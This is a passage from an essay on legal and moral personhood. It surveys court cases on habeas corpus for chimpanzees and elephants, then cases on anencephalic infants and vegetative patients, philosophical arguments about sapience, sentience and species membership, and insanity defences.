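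The courts could have defended their position better by arguing that a state that tested its members before granting them basic rights would put disabled people at risk. Officials have a terrible record of deciding which humans were fit for protection. This is a strong reason for protecting every human being without a test, but not for excluding everyone else, since a court could keep that rule for humans and grant chimpanzees rights on other grounds.

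Fahey preferred to set aside the word "person" and ask whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty. He thought the answer would depend on the nature of chimpanzees, and he listed evidence that they remember the past, plan for the future, recognise themselves in mirrors, and show compassion and depression when a member of their community dies. He ended by saying he now doubted whether the court had been right to refuse to hear the first appeals in 2015.

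### The philosophers' brief

Fahey took some of his material from seventeen philosophers who had filed a brief supporting the appeal. One of them, in *Confronting a manifest injustice* (Impact Ethics, 2018), called Fahey's opinion striking. The philosophers thought the courts had confused different ideas of what makes someone a person, and they examined four of these ideas in turn.

- *Species.* On this view persons are simply members of *Homo sapiens*. The philosophers objected that species are biological groups that shade into one another over evolutionary time, and that membership of one does not explain why anybody should have rights.
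- *Social contract.* They argued that the courts had the theory backwards. For the classical writers, people who make the contract already have rights, and the agreement turns them into citizens. It does not turn them into persons.
- *Community.* Perhaps a person is anyone with a place in a network of human relationships of care and dependence. This view includes infants, but it is hard to see why it would leave out chimpanzees whom humans have raised and who depend on humans for everything.
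- *Capacities.* On this view a being is a person if it has enough of a cluster of abilities and traits, such as autonomy, self-awareness, emotion and sociability. The philosophers thought that chimpanzees have enough of them, and they gave most weight to autonomy.

The brief's main argument is that any criterion courts use for personhood, other than simply being human, will either include at least some chimpanzees or exclude some people.

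The argument against the 2014 ruling is good, but its four grounds don't help the chimpanzees equally. The community ground supports Tommy's case but would do little for a chimpanzee that had never met a human, and it would also seem to count a family dog as a person. The capacities ground depends on how much autonomy requires. According to Fahey, the philosophers cited evidence that chimpanzees start intentional actions themselves, with adequate information and free of controlling influences. That closely matches DeGrazia's account of autonomy, but DeGrazia also requires an autonomous agent to act in light of her own values. It is much harder to establish whether a chimpanzee has values in that sense or only preferences.

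Of the arguments in this litigation, the capacities ground also comes closest to the legal claim that the law does or should recognise persons by their sapience and sentience. But the philosophers offered it as a reason to protect chimpanzees. They did not argue that chimpanzees deserve blame, and their case would be no weaker if the sapience requirement were true.

### Happy

The Court of Appeals decided the question in 2022, in a case about Happy, an Asian elephant who had come to the Bronx Zoo in 1977. Two elephants there attacked her first companion and injured her so badly that the zoo put her down. A later companion fell ill, and by 2022 Happy lived apart from the zoo's only other elephant. Happy was the first elephant to pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection as itself. The trial judge found Happy intelligent and autonomous and was "extremely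 sympathetic", but considered herself bound by the chimpanzee rulings.

The Court of Appeals ruled against Happy by five votes to two. For the majority, DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, accepted that elephants are intelligent and that animals are "unquestionably" sentient, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans", not because of their autonomy, intelligence or emotion.

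DiFiore also repeated the duties argument in a milder form. Courts have often connected legal personhood with the capacity for duties, she wrote, and animals can take on duties "neither individually nor collectively". She rejected the comparison with companies because companies also bear duties and cannot be held in custody.

Her other reasons were practical. Habeas corpus leads to release, but the petition asked for Happy's transfer to a sanctuary, which she regarded as another form of confinement. In her view, a ruling for Happy would also throw farming, medical research and pet ownership into doubt. Judges would have no clear way to tell which species qualified or who could sue for them, so she thought the matter belonged to the legislature.

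The practical reasons have no bearing on whether an elephant can be a moral agent, but DiFiore's reliance on species contradicts the descriptive half of the legal claim. Under her ruling, an animal can have self-awareness, long-term memory, empathy and a capacity to suffer and still not be a person whom the writ protects, while a newborn human with very little of this is one. New York law therefore does not define persons by sapience and sentience, at least for this purpose.

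Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting from DiFiore's opinion, said that the majority had asked the wrong question about Happy, an elephant. He thought the duties argument confuses those who can grant rights with those who can hold them. If I have a right that you stay off my land, you have a duty to do so, but I need not have one in return. Similarly, a law against torturing dogs gives dogs a right without imposing any duty on them. Wilson pointed out that English and American judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, whom the law of the time treated as property, and to release wives and children from violent homes. DiFiore called the comparison "odious". Both dissenters replied that they were not equating those people with elephants, but arguing that the writ had long been available to beings whom the law did not fully recognise.

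Wilson also challenged the claim that chimpanzees and elephants cannot bear responsibilities. Dogs guard livestock and work for the police, elephants look after their extended families, and Happy could trample her keepers but doesn't. These examples show that people can trust some animals, sometimes with their lives, but trusting an animal is different from holding it answerable. If a guard dog lets a wolf through, the farmer may retrain or replace it, but he can't ask it to explain itself. Wilson's argument therefore weakens the idea that rights depend on duties more than it weakens the idea that animals lack duties.

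He would have sent the case back for a hearing, at which the trial judge would weigh the value to Happy, the zoo and the public of keeping her confined against the value of moving her. Judge Jenny Rivera would have ordered the transfer. She considered it circular for the majority to reserve the writ for humans on the ground that they are human. In her view any autonomous being has a right not to be held captive merely for human entertainment.

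The majority reasonably asked both dissenters whether dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens would also qualify, if elephants do and ants don't. The dissenters answered that domestic animals are different because humans have bred them to live with us. Breeding may explain why a dog suffers less than an elephant from living in a confined space, and so why its confinement might be lawful, but it doesn't show that a pig has less autonomy than an elephant, and Rivera had made autonomy the test. Wilson's position was easier to defend, because he wanted judges to examine each animal and each confinement separately, as they do in child custody cases. Under his approach, though, nobody would know in advance which animals had the right.

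British legal academics told the court that Happy could hold a right to liberty under either of the main theories of rights. Under the interest theory, her interest in liberty would be enough. Under the will theory, a representative could choose for her whether to enforce the zoo's duty or waive it. If that is correct, the will theory excludes fewer beings than its critics suppose, and infants could also hold rights under it. The majority did not address this argument.

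### Colorado and Michigan

The Nonhuman Rights Project has since taken the same argument to other states. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6-0 against its claim on behalf of five African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, at a zoo in Colorado Springs. Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote, as quoted in the ABA Journal, that the case "boils down to whether an elephant is a person", and that since an elephant is not one, the elephants could not bring a habeas claim. ArcaMax reported that the court also found that even if elephants were persons, their confinement would not be unlawful, because the zoo held them under laws that allow zoos to display animals in this way.

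The Michigan case concerned seven chimpanzees at a private roadside zoo in the village of Wallace. The petition alleged that they lacked company and spent whole winters indoors. A trial judge refused it without a hearing. In October 2025, the state's Court of Appeals upheld the refusal and held that chimpanzees are not persons who can seek the writ (Ackerman, 2025, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*).

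Ackerman based part of the ruling on the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who had drawn on Genesis to describe animals as the property of mankind. He also revived an older form of the duties argument, writing that a central part of being a person is the capacity to give up some natural liberty and obey the laws of the community, which chimpanzees cannot do.

The Michigan version differs from the one in Tommy's case because it makes personhood depend on the ability to enter an agreement, which takes more than the ability to follow a rule. A sheepdog can learn to leave the lambs alone, but it cannot consent to a system of laws. The Michigan version therefore requires more sapience. This makes it easier to argue that chimpanzees don't qualify as persons, but it also makes it harder to explain why toddlers qualify.

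In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, saying only that it was not persuaded that it should review the questions. Only Justice Welch (2026) dissented. She doubted that a British jurist's reading of Genesis was a sound basis for Michigan law today. She also adopted an objection from a brief by the philosophers Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner, who argued that no classical social contract theorist thought basic rights come from the ability to bear duties. John Locke, for example, held that people have natural rights before there is any society, and that governments exist to protect them.

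The historical point weakens the authority behind the duties argument more than the argument itself, because a judge could drop Locke and Hobbes and still maintain that rights should depend on duties. Welch answered that position too, arguing, as Fahey had eight years earlier, that the rule would deny habeas corpus to humans who cannot make decisions because of age or infirmity.

Welch also retold a story from the application for leave to appeal about Bruno, a chimpanzee in a biomedical laboratory who had learned some American Sign Language. A researcher asked Bruno his name, and Bruno signed "KEY OUT". When the researcher signed back that he couldn't help, Bruno walked to the back of his cage with his shoulders down. This is one researcher's account of one exchange, and apes' signs are notoriously easy to over-interpret. Taken at face value, the story is good evidence that Bruno wanted to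 leave and understood what a key was for. That would suggest he had an interest in liberty and some capacity to pursue his ends by communicating them. It would not show whether he could have recognised a duty to someone else.

In August 2026 the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) asked the Michigan Supreme Court to think again.

### Sandra, Cecilia and Estrellita

Some Latin American courts have been more receptive, though they often granted less than the headlines suggested. Two weeks after the 2014 ruling on Tommy, an Argentine federal court wrote that Sandra, an orangutan in the Buenos Aires zoo, was a subject of rights. The judges passed the matter to the city's courts and did not order her release, but newspapers around the world reported that she had won habeas corpus.

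A city judge, Elena Liberatori, took up Sandra's case in 2015 under a different procedure, the *amparo*, which Argentines use to protect constitutional rights quickly. She recognised Sandra as a subject of rights and ordered the city to give her suitable living conditions, which experts would advise on. The order did not require a move to a sanctuary, but Sandra went to one in Florida in 2019.

In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in the zoo at Mendoza. The judge declared Cecilia a non-human subject of rights and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the following year. Wilson cited the case in his dissent on Happy. Mauricio reasoned that great apes can hold rights but cannot exercise them for themselves, much as the law says of young children. Her reasoning is close to the distinction between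 passive and active incidents of personhood, and it avoids the duties argument by treating the inability to bear duties as a reason to appoint a representative.

Estrellita was a woolly monkey whom a librarian in Ecuador had kept at home for about eighteen years. In 2019 the authorities seized her because private ownership of wild animals was illegal. They put her in a zoo, where she died within weeks. The librarian, who had not heard of the death, petitioned for habeas corpus to get her back. The Constitutional Court ruled in January 2022 that wild animals have rights of their own as part of nature, which Ecuador's constitution protects. It found that people had violated Estrellita's rights by taking her from the wild, and that officials had violated them by failing to consider her particular needs when they seized her. The court also told the authorities to prepare new rules and legislation.

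The Ecuadorian judges' approach resembles laws that give rights to rivers, in that they neither treated Estrellita as a kind of human being nor based her rights on an ability to reason. In 2020, the High Court in Islamabad relied on sentience when it ordered an elephant's transfer from a zoo. The court reasoned that every animal, which would include a mouse as much as an ape, is a sentient being with natural rights to an environment that meets its needs.

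In 2017, a chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court granted habeas corpus to a bear. Wilson relied on that decision too, although Colombia's Constitutional Court had already rejected the use of habeas corpus for the bear.

These cases refute the duties argument as a general description of law, because some legal systems have given enforceable rights to animals on whom they impose no duties. The cases do not show that any animal is a moral agent, because all the courts protected the animals as beings that others could wrong, without asking whether the animals could do wrong. Mauricio's reference to chimpanzees' mental abilities gives a little support to the proposal that law *should* track sapience and sentience. The Islamabad court's decision supports only the sentience part of that proposal.

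### The monkey's photographs

Personhood is also a separate question from standing, which is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. A lawsuit over a monkey's photographs showed the difference. In 2011, on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, a crested macaque took several pictures of himself with a camera belonging to the photographer David Slater, who published them. In 2015 the animal rights organisation PETA sued Slater in California on behalf of the macaque, whom it called Naruto, for infringing the monkey's copyright.

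In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court considered whether Naruto had standing under both the Constitution and the Copyright Act. The Constitution requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The judges held that Naruto met this requirement, since PETA claimed that he owned the pictures and had lost the income from them. They were following their court's 2004 ruling, in a case about whales and dolphins, that nothing in the Constitution prevents an animal from bringing a case. But the statute must also authorize the plaintiff to sue, and Naruto lost because the Copyright Act does not expressly authorize animals to do so.

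Neither the judges' finding that Naruto, a macaque, had a constitutional case nor their dismissal of it depended on whether he was a person or a thing. The judges also doubted that PETA could act as his "next friend", someone who sues on behalf of a plaintiff unable to do so, because the rules for next friends were written for human beings.

In 2015, a New York trial judge treated standing and personhood as separate questions in a case about Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees at a state university. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, she held that the Nonhuman Rights Project had standing to bring the petition, but that the ruling on Tommy obliged her to find that the chimpanzees were not persons. In the Colorado case, the elephants lacked standing because they were not persons. This link between standing and personhood comes from habeas corpus, which the law offers to persons,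 and does not apply to standing in general.

Copyright might have tested agency better than habeas corpus does, because an author has to do something, whereas habeas corpus requires only that the prisoner be confined. But the judges decided the case of the macaque Naruto without ruling on whether he was an author or whether he knew that pressing the button would make a picture.

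## Newborns and patients without consciousness

A newborn baby can plan less than Tommy the chimpanzee and would fail the mirror test that Happy the elephant passed. Yet every judge who rejected a petition on behalf of those animals would have heard one on behalf of a baby. Newborns almost certainly feel pain, but they do not weigh reasons for and against what they do. Infants born without most of the brain and patients who have permanently lost consciousness seem to lack sentience as well as sapience. The law treats all of these human beings as persons. In Kurki's terms, they have the passive incidents of personhood but none of the active ones.

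Newborns and patients without consciousness are not counterexamples to the sapience or sentience requirement, because those requirements are claims about moral agents. Nobody thinks a baby who scratches her mother's face has done something wrong. These cases are a bigger problem for the descriptive half of the legal claim, because some of these legal persons seem to have neither capacity.

The rest of the theory is at risk only if someone adds that a being must be a moral agent to deserve protection. The judges who used the duties argument against chimpanzees came close to saying this. A theory that denies agency to newborns would then also deny them protection, and most people would rather reject the theory than accept that.

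### An argument that runs in two directions

The argument from marginal cases, which Judge Fahey used in Tommy's case, starts from the same gap between what some humans can do and how we think others should treat them. Daniel Dombrowski, a historian of the argument, traces it to Porphyry, a third-century philosopher who opposed eating meat. Peter Singer is its best-known modern defender. He and others use it to raise the status of animals:

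1. It would be seriously wrong to perform painful experiments on a newborn, or on someone with a profound intellectual disability, for the benefit of other people.
2. If so, some morally relevant characteristic of that human being makes it wrong.
3. Any such characteristic that all these human beings have, some animals have too.
4. So it would be seriously wrong to do the same to those animals.

Singer supports the third step by going through candidate properties. All human beings can feel pain, but so can many animals. Only human beings can solve hard mathematical problems, but many of them can't.

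The other version threatens the status of some humans:

1. Only sapient beings have full moral status.
2. Newborns and some other human beings are not sapient.
3. So those human beings do not have full moral status.

Both versions rely on the philosophers' point in Tommy's case that no mental capacity is shared by all humans and absent in all animals. They differ over which conviction to keep. Someone who is certain that babies have full moral status will conclude that this status doesn't require sapience, while someone who is certain that it does will give babies' claims less weight. Anyone who wants to keep the common view that all humans and no animals have full moral status has to base that status on something other than an individual's present mental capacities.

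Many people object to the word "marginal". Bostrom and Yudkowsky put "marginal humans" in quotation marks and call the phrase unfortunate. The word suggests that disabled people are at the edge of humanity, and people have long used comparisons between disabled people and animals to excuse neglect and cruelty. It also fits newborns poorly, since everyone was once a newborn. A person is marginal only relative to some test, such as sapience, and the test may be flawed. Some animal advocates now prefer the name "argument from species overlap". The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, objects to both the word and the comparison with animals.

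### Two infants without a cerebrum

*In re T.A.C.P.* (1992), decided by the Supreme Court of Florida, concerned a girl with anencephaly. Infants with this condition are missing a large part of the skull and have no recognisable cerebral hemispheres, the upper part of the brain. A working brain stem may keep the heart and lungs going for a few days. The girl's parents learned of the diagnosis about eight months into the pregnancy. They wanted to donate her organs to other sick children and agreed to a caesarean birth, hoping it would protect the organs. They then asked for her to be declared legally dead, but her doctors refused because they feared civil or criminal liability. Waiting for her brain stem to fail would not have solved the problem, because the organs are usually unfit for transplant by then.

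The trial judge, Estella Moriarty, also refused. The Los Angeles Times' *When the State Makes a Family Tragedy Worse* quotes her as saying, "Death is fact, not an opinion." She told the parents that she could not authorise anyone to take their baby's life to save another child. The baby died during the appeal, but the state's highest court decided the case anyway because the question was likely to come up again.

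Justice Kogan, writing for the court, drew on a medical task force's report that infants with anencephaly are permanently unconscious by definition. According to the report, they may pull away from something painful by reflex but presumably cannot suffer, though nobody had established this beyond all doubt. Kogan based the decision on the definition of death rather than on these findings. He held that a person in Florida is dead when heartbeat and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or, if machines are maintaining those functions, when the entire brain has stopped working. The girl had a heartbeat and was breathing, so she was alive under that definition.

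The court could have made an exception for anencephaly. But Kogan wrote that judges should change the common law only when public necessity or fundamental rights demand it, and he found no consensus on whether the organs would be useful or whether taking them would be ethical or constitutional. Between 30% and 50% of American children under two who needed a transplant died waiting for one, but by 1990 only twelve transplants from infants with anencephaly had succeeded. Kogan mentioned the fear that declaring these infants dead would make them "nonpersons" and endanger other people who lack cognition, but he expressly declined to say whether the fear was justified.

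The Supreme Court of Florida protected the girl without requiring her to show any mental capacity, and the judges never explained why a living human body with no mind should have a right to life. Their ruling is good evidence of what the law was, but it gives little support to any claim about what makes someone matter morally.

In October 1992 another girl with anencephaly was born in Virginia, and her mother insisted that doctors put her on a ventilator whenever she had trouble breathing. The hospital considered this pointless and asked a federal court to rule that it had to provide only warmth, food and water. The baby's father and her court-appointed guardian sided with the hospital.

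In *In the Matter of Baby "K"* (1994), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled by two votes to one that a hospital had to put Baby K, an infant with anencephaly, on a ventilator when she couldn't breathe. Congress had passed a law to stop hospitals turning away emergency patients who couldn't pay, and the law required stabilising treatment for "any individual" with an emergency condition. The hospital argued that it was treating Baby K like any other infant with anencephaly. Judge Wilkins replied that the emergency was her failure to breathe, and that the hospital would have put any other infant with that problem on a ventilator. He thought it was beyond the judges' function to decide whether the treatment was morally right. Judge Sprouse dissented because he thought Congress had never meant to control the decisions doctors and families make about dying patients.

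The trial court had given a second reason, which the appeals judges did not consider. It held that refusing to help Baby K breathe because of her anencephaly would be illegal discrimination against a disabled person. On that reasoning, having no consciousness is a disability that a person can have, but under a theory that bases personhood on sapience and sentience, Baby K would not have been a person.

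Baby K lived for about two and a half years. The longest survival the Florida task force could confirm for an infant with anencephaly was two months.

### Anthony Bland

The House of Lords' *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993) concerned an adult who had once had every capacity in question. Anthony Bland was 17 when the crush at the Hillsborough football ground in April 1989 cut off the oxygen to his brain, destroying his cerebral cortex but leaving the brain stem working. Doctors then called his condition a persistent vegetative state. His eyes opened and he breathed unaided, but he could not see, hear or feel, and surgeons operated on him without anaesthetic. Nurses fed him through a tube. After several months his doctor and his family wanted to stop the feeding, but a coroner warned the doctor that he might be prosecuted. The hospital asked the courts for a ruling, and the lawyer appointed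 to represent Bland argued that stopping would be murder.

Five judges in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, unanimously allowed the doctors to stop. Lord Goff began from "the simple fact that, in law, Anthony is still alive". He reasoned that ending the feeding was an omission, and that an omission is unlawful only if it breaches a duty. Doctors have a duty to treat an unconscious patient in his best interests. For Goff, the right question was whether prolonging Bland's life by this treatment was in his interests. He concluded that it was not, because Bland was totally unconscious and would never improve. A lethal injection would still have been murder, and an outsider who crept in and disconnected a patient's life support would not have had the doctors' defence.

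Lord Mustill reached the same result, but he did not think dying was in Bland's interests, because Bland had "no best interests of any kind". He reasoned that once there was no hope of recovery, Bland had no interest in being kept alive either, so the doctors no longer had a duty to feed him. Mustill called the distinction between acts and omissions morally and intellectually dubious, but thought judges had to work with it.

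Bland's lack of sentience affected what others owed him, but it would still have been murder to kill him. Goff said that doctors must weigh the burdens of treatment against the benefits for a patient who can still experience something, but that for Bland there was nothing to weigh. English law therefore treated sentience as relevant to what could benefit a person, but not to who counted as a person. The UK Supreme Court later held more generally that the basic question is whether it is lawful to give treatment, and that doctors may give it only if it is in the patient's best interests, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court*.

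In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the withdrawal of a ventilator from Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state. According to Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, the decision's moral basis was a neurologist's testimony that Quinlan had lost a "cognitive sapient" state. Even in this case, the court was deciding what treatment a living person should receive.

### Patients who only seem unaware

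One expert described Bland as the worst vegetative case he had ever seen, and scans showed fluid where his cortex had been. In less extreme cases, doctors have traditionally judged awareness from behaviour, for example by asking a patient to squeeze a hand or watching whether her eyes follow a mirror. A patient who understands the request but cannot move would fail the first test.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman five months after an injury had left her in a vegetative state. According to the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through her home. Her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same tasks.

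In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) looked for such responses in the pooled records of a much larger group, 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres. Trained examiners scored each patient's behaviour at the bedside on a standard scale. Within a week of that examination, the patient heard commands such as "imagine playing tennis" or "open and close your hand" during functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, or EEG, which records its electrical activity. The examiners did not know the results of these tests.

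| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Response to commands on MRI or EEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None visible | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible | 112 | 43 (38%) |

About half of the 60 patients behind the one-in-four figure had shown some other sign of consciousness, such as following an object with their eyes. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply that examiners had judged roughly 140 of the 241 patients to be unconscious, and that about 28 of them, or one in five, responded to commands on MRI or EEG. Rates at individual centres ranged from 2% to 45%. The sample was also not representative of all such patients. The Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024) notes that many joined because their families had heard of the study and contacted the researchers.

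The second row of the table shows that more than 60% of the patients who visibly followed commands had no response on either brain test, so the tests often miss an ability that is there. Hawkins describes a patient in an earlier study who failed the scanner task, recovered, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that a patient doesn't understand, although a positive result is strong evidence that the patient does.

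To pass, a patient has to understand speech, remember the instruction and keep at the task for minutes. These abilities belong to sapience. The tests do not show what the patient feels, but a patient who is consciously imagining tennis has at least some experience. The bedside examination can therefore miss both sapience and sentience. The patient might also still be a moral agent, since the theory does not require an agent's decisions to be visible. A woman who can't move a finger could decide to forgive the driver who hit her. These results cast little doubt on the diagnosis of the infants with anencephaly, whose cerebral hemispheres were missing altogether.

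Hidden awareness complicates the legal cases in which the damage is less clear. In a later English case that reached the UK Supreme Court, an expert thought doctors would have needed to assess the patient, Mr Y, further and over a longer period to be sure he was permanently vegetative.

Hawkins answers by presuming that unresponsive patients are conscious, a policy Matthew Braddock calls "precautionary personhood". Denying personhood to someone who is conscious is a worse mistake than ascribing it to someone who is not. This is a good reason to give such patients pain relief and to talk to them. But the presumption protects patients only because they may be conscious, so it would not protect a patient like Bland, since there was no real doubt that he was unconscious.

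### Membership of a kind

Newborns are a problem for a theory that uses sapience to decide who has full moral status as well as who is a moral agent, but not for one that uses it only to identify moral agents. The most popular response is that an individual has full status if she belongs to a kind whose members normally have the relevant capacities. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, reports that this is one of the usual grounds for extending full status to disabled people and patients in comas. The libertarian philosopher Tibor Machan compares such people to broken chairs, which are still chairs even though nobody can sit on them.

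The main objection to judging individuals by the standard of their species is that it makes one individual's status depend on the abilities of others. This objection also applies to the New York judges' appeal to what humans can do collectively. James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee who had somehow learned to read and write. If we had to treat each individual by the standard of its species, we could refuse him a university place because chimpanzees normally can't read, which would be absurd. Christopher Grau defends the appeal to humanity by replying that every justification has to stop somewhere, and that simply valuing humanity is no more arbitrary than simply valuing rationality. Even if he is right, his defense no longer explains moral status by sapience.

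The repair also conflicts with two principles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend. Each concerns two beings with the same functionality (they can do the same things) and the same conscious experience.

- *Substrate non-discrimination.* If they differ only in the material that implements them, they have the same moral status.
- *Ontogeny non-discrimination.* If they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

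Suppose Anna is a girl whose mind will never develop beyond that of a baby a few months old. Beth is a living duplicate of Anna that scientists assembled in a laboratory. Cara is a silicon machine, built in the same laboratory, with the same abilities and experiences as Beth. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not claim that such a machine is possible. Anna and Beth differ only in origin, and Beth and Cara differ only in material. Neither difference affects moral status, so all three have the same status. But if most machines of Cara's kind have minds no more developed than hers, the repair gives full status to Anna and denies it to Cara.

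A defender could say that the principles don't apply, because Anna and Cara also differ in kind. But it is hard to say what that difference is. If Anna is human because of her biology and her parents, the difference in kind is just a difference in material and origin, which the principles rule out as grounds for different status. If instead a kind is defined by what its typical members can do, Cara would gain full status once her makers had built enough cleverer machines of the same kind, even though Cara herself hadn't changed.

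The defender can also reject the principles. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that caring about substrate would be like racism, because material matters no more in itself than skin colour does. That comparison assumes the point in dispute, so it won't persuade someone who thinks being human matters in itself. Their own view is also open to objection. They hold that a child with anencephaly has a different moral status from other children because she has no mind, and that it makes no difference whether nature or a medical procedure caused the condition. The Florida judges declined to draw a very similar distinction.

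### Potential, relationships and unequal status

Another way to include newborns is to count potential, since most babies will become sapient adults if others look after them. This conflicts less directly with the non-discrimination principles, because a machine that would develop in the same way could have the same claim. But the potential to qualify for something doesn't usually bring the benefits of qualifying. A six-year-old who will probably vote one day still can't vote now. Counting potential also leaves out the two infants with anencephaly and Anthony Bland, none of whom had any prospect of becoming sapient. Counting past capacities as well would include Bland but not the infants. McKeown notes that potential also extends some status to embryos, though less straightforwardly, and many people who would protect every newborn don't accept that.

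Kittay bases what we owe people on relationships rather than on a list of their abilities. She argues that everyone is some mother's child, and that a mother's care for her child obliges the rest of us to treat the child as someone who matters. Kittay's view captures something that is missing from accounts based on capacities, because the parents in all three legal cases plainly saw their child as a particular person and not as a borderline case.

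The usual objection is that a baby whom nobody loves matters just as much as one with devoted parents. Kittay can answer that an abandoned baby is still someone's child and that other people ought to provide the care her parents did not. But if being born to a human mother is enough, even one who doesn't care for her child, the account again rests on membership of a kind. If actual care is what counts, chimpanzees raised by humans would qualify too, as the philosophers said of the community view in Tommy's case. Relationships also don't settle what should happen to a child. One mother wanted her daughter on a ventilator and another wanted hers declared dead so that other babies could live, though nothing suggests that either loved her child less.

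The last option is to accept that some human beings have a lower status. Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, so a newborn's pain counts as much as a similar pain in an adult. But he thinks killing is a more serious wrong when the victim is aware of itself as existing over time and has plans for the future, which is not true of newborns. In *The Ethics of Killing*, Jeff McMahan argues that individuals above some threshold of mental capacity are owed equal respect, and that the wrongness of killing an individual below it depends on the strength of that individual's interest in continuing to live. Both want much better treatment for animals, and McMahan allows that parents and others with special ties to a child have additional reasons to protect her.

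Most people think this conclusion shows that one of the premises must be false. Singer would answer that people have been equally sure of many prejudices. A more practical objection is that somebody has to decide who falls below the line, and doctors make mistakes. Several dozen patients in the Bodien study could follow an instruction, though nobody at the bedside could see them doing so. Such mistakes don't refute Singer or McMahan, whose claims concern an individual's actual capacities, but they are a strong reason to keep their distinctions out of the law of homicide.

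Lord Mustill rejected the suggestion in American cases that the state's interest in preserving life weakens as the quality of the life declines. He called the idea that illness makes one life worth less than another the first step on "a very dangerous road". He could still let the doctors stop feeding Bland, because he asked only whether the feeding benefited him.

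## Children, mental illness and intellectual disability in the courts

A newborn has none of the active incidents of legal personhood, and an ordinary adult has all of them. Courts also deal with people in between, such as children who kill, people with delusions and adults with intellectual disabilities. All of them can feel, so sentience does not set them apart from other defendants. They differ in sapience, which comes in degrees. A nine-year-old understands more about promises than a six-year-old does, and that understanding develops gradually. But courts have to make yes-or-no decisions about whether someone is guilty or bound by a contract.

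A criminal court decides whether a defendant was responsible for a particular act at the time he did it, without having to decide whether he is a moral agent in general. A man who shoots a stranger during a psychotic episode can still be fully to blame for cheating a friend at cards a month earlier, when he was well.

American courts sometimes examine the same defendant's mind at three different times. They judge insanity by his state of mind at the time of the act, and fitness for trial by whether he can follow the proceedings and help with his defence. If he is on death row, they may also have to decide whether he is fit for execution. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that a state may not execute a prisoner whose mental condition prevents him from rationally understanding why he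 is to die. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that forgetting the crime does not by itself bar execution, since a man with dementia who can't remember a murder may still understand that the state is punishing him for it.

### Three tests of insanity

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot and killed Edward Drummond, the British prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. A jury acquitted M'Naghten, who believed that his political enemies were persecuting him. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law on insanity. Under the rule they gave, a defendant has a defence if disease of the mind caused such a "defect of reason" that either of these was true:

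- He did not know the nature and quality of what he was doing.
- He knew what he was doing but did not know that it was wrong.

In the US Supreme Court's *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), Justice Elena Kagan called the two grounds for an insanity defence under the traditional M'Naghten rule "cognitive incapacity" and "moral incapacity". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, illustrated them with two imaginary killers. One shoots a person because his illness makes him think the victim is a dog. The other knows he is shooting a person but thinks a dog ordered him to do it. Both have a defence under the M'Naghten rule.

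The judges of 1843 left some doubt about what "wrong" means. Most American states that adopted the rule first asked whether the defendant knew his act was immoral. In 2020, Kagan counted sixteen states that asked whether he knew it was illegal.

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code sec. 4.01*, a model statute for state legislators, has a broader test. A defendant is not responsible if, because of mental disease or defect, he lacked "substantial capacity" to appreciate the criminality of his conduct or to conform his conduct to the law. Legislatures can replace "criminality" with "wrongfulness", which the text gives in brackets. Unlike M'Naghten's test, this one does not require total incapacity, and it may give a defence to someone who knew he was doing wrong but could not stop himself. Most federal courts used some version of it until 1984, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's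 *Insanity—Prior Law*. After a jury acquitted John Hinckley of trying to murder President Reagan, Congress replaced it with a test that left out the part about control.

The model test is close to a test of whether the defendant was reasons-responsive. A defendant who can't appreciate that his act is wrong fails to recognise a reason against it, and one who can't conform his conduct to the law fails to act on that reason. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the ability to recognise reasons receptivity and the ability to act on them reactivity.

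Kansas has the narrowest of the three tests. Since the 1990s, a defendant there has been able to use mental illness as a defence only to show that he lacked the mental state the crime requires. For murder, that mental state is usually an intention to kill a human being. Breyer's first killer lacked that intention because he thought he was shooting a dog. The second killer intended to kill a person, so he is guilty in Kansas.

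### A killer who believes God commands it

Imagine a man called Adam who has schizophrenia and hears God order him to shoot his neighbour to save the city from a flood. Adam knows that the gun is loaded, that his neighbour will die and that killing is a crime, and he expects the police to arrest him. But he believes it is his duty to shoot.

| Test | What the court must decide | Result for Adam |
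| --- | --- | --- |
| M'Naghten, with "wrong" meaning immoral | Whether he knew the killing was morally wrong | Probably excused |
| M'Naghten, with "wrong" meaning illegal | Whether he knew the killing was against the law | Guilty |
| Model Penal Code, with "wrongfulness" | Whether he could appreciate that it was wrong, and whether he could control himself | Probably excused |
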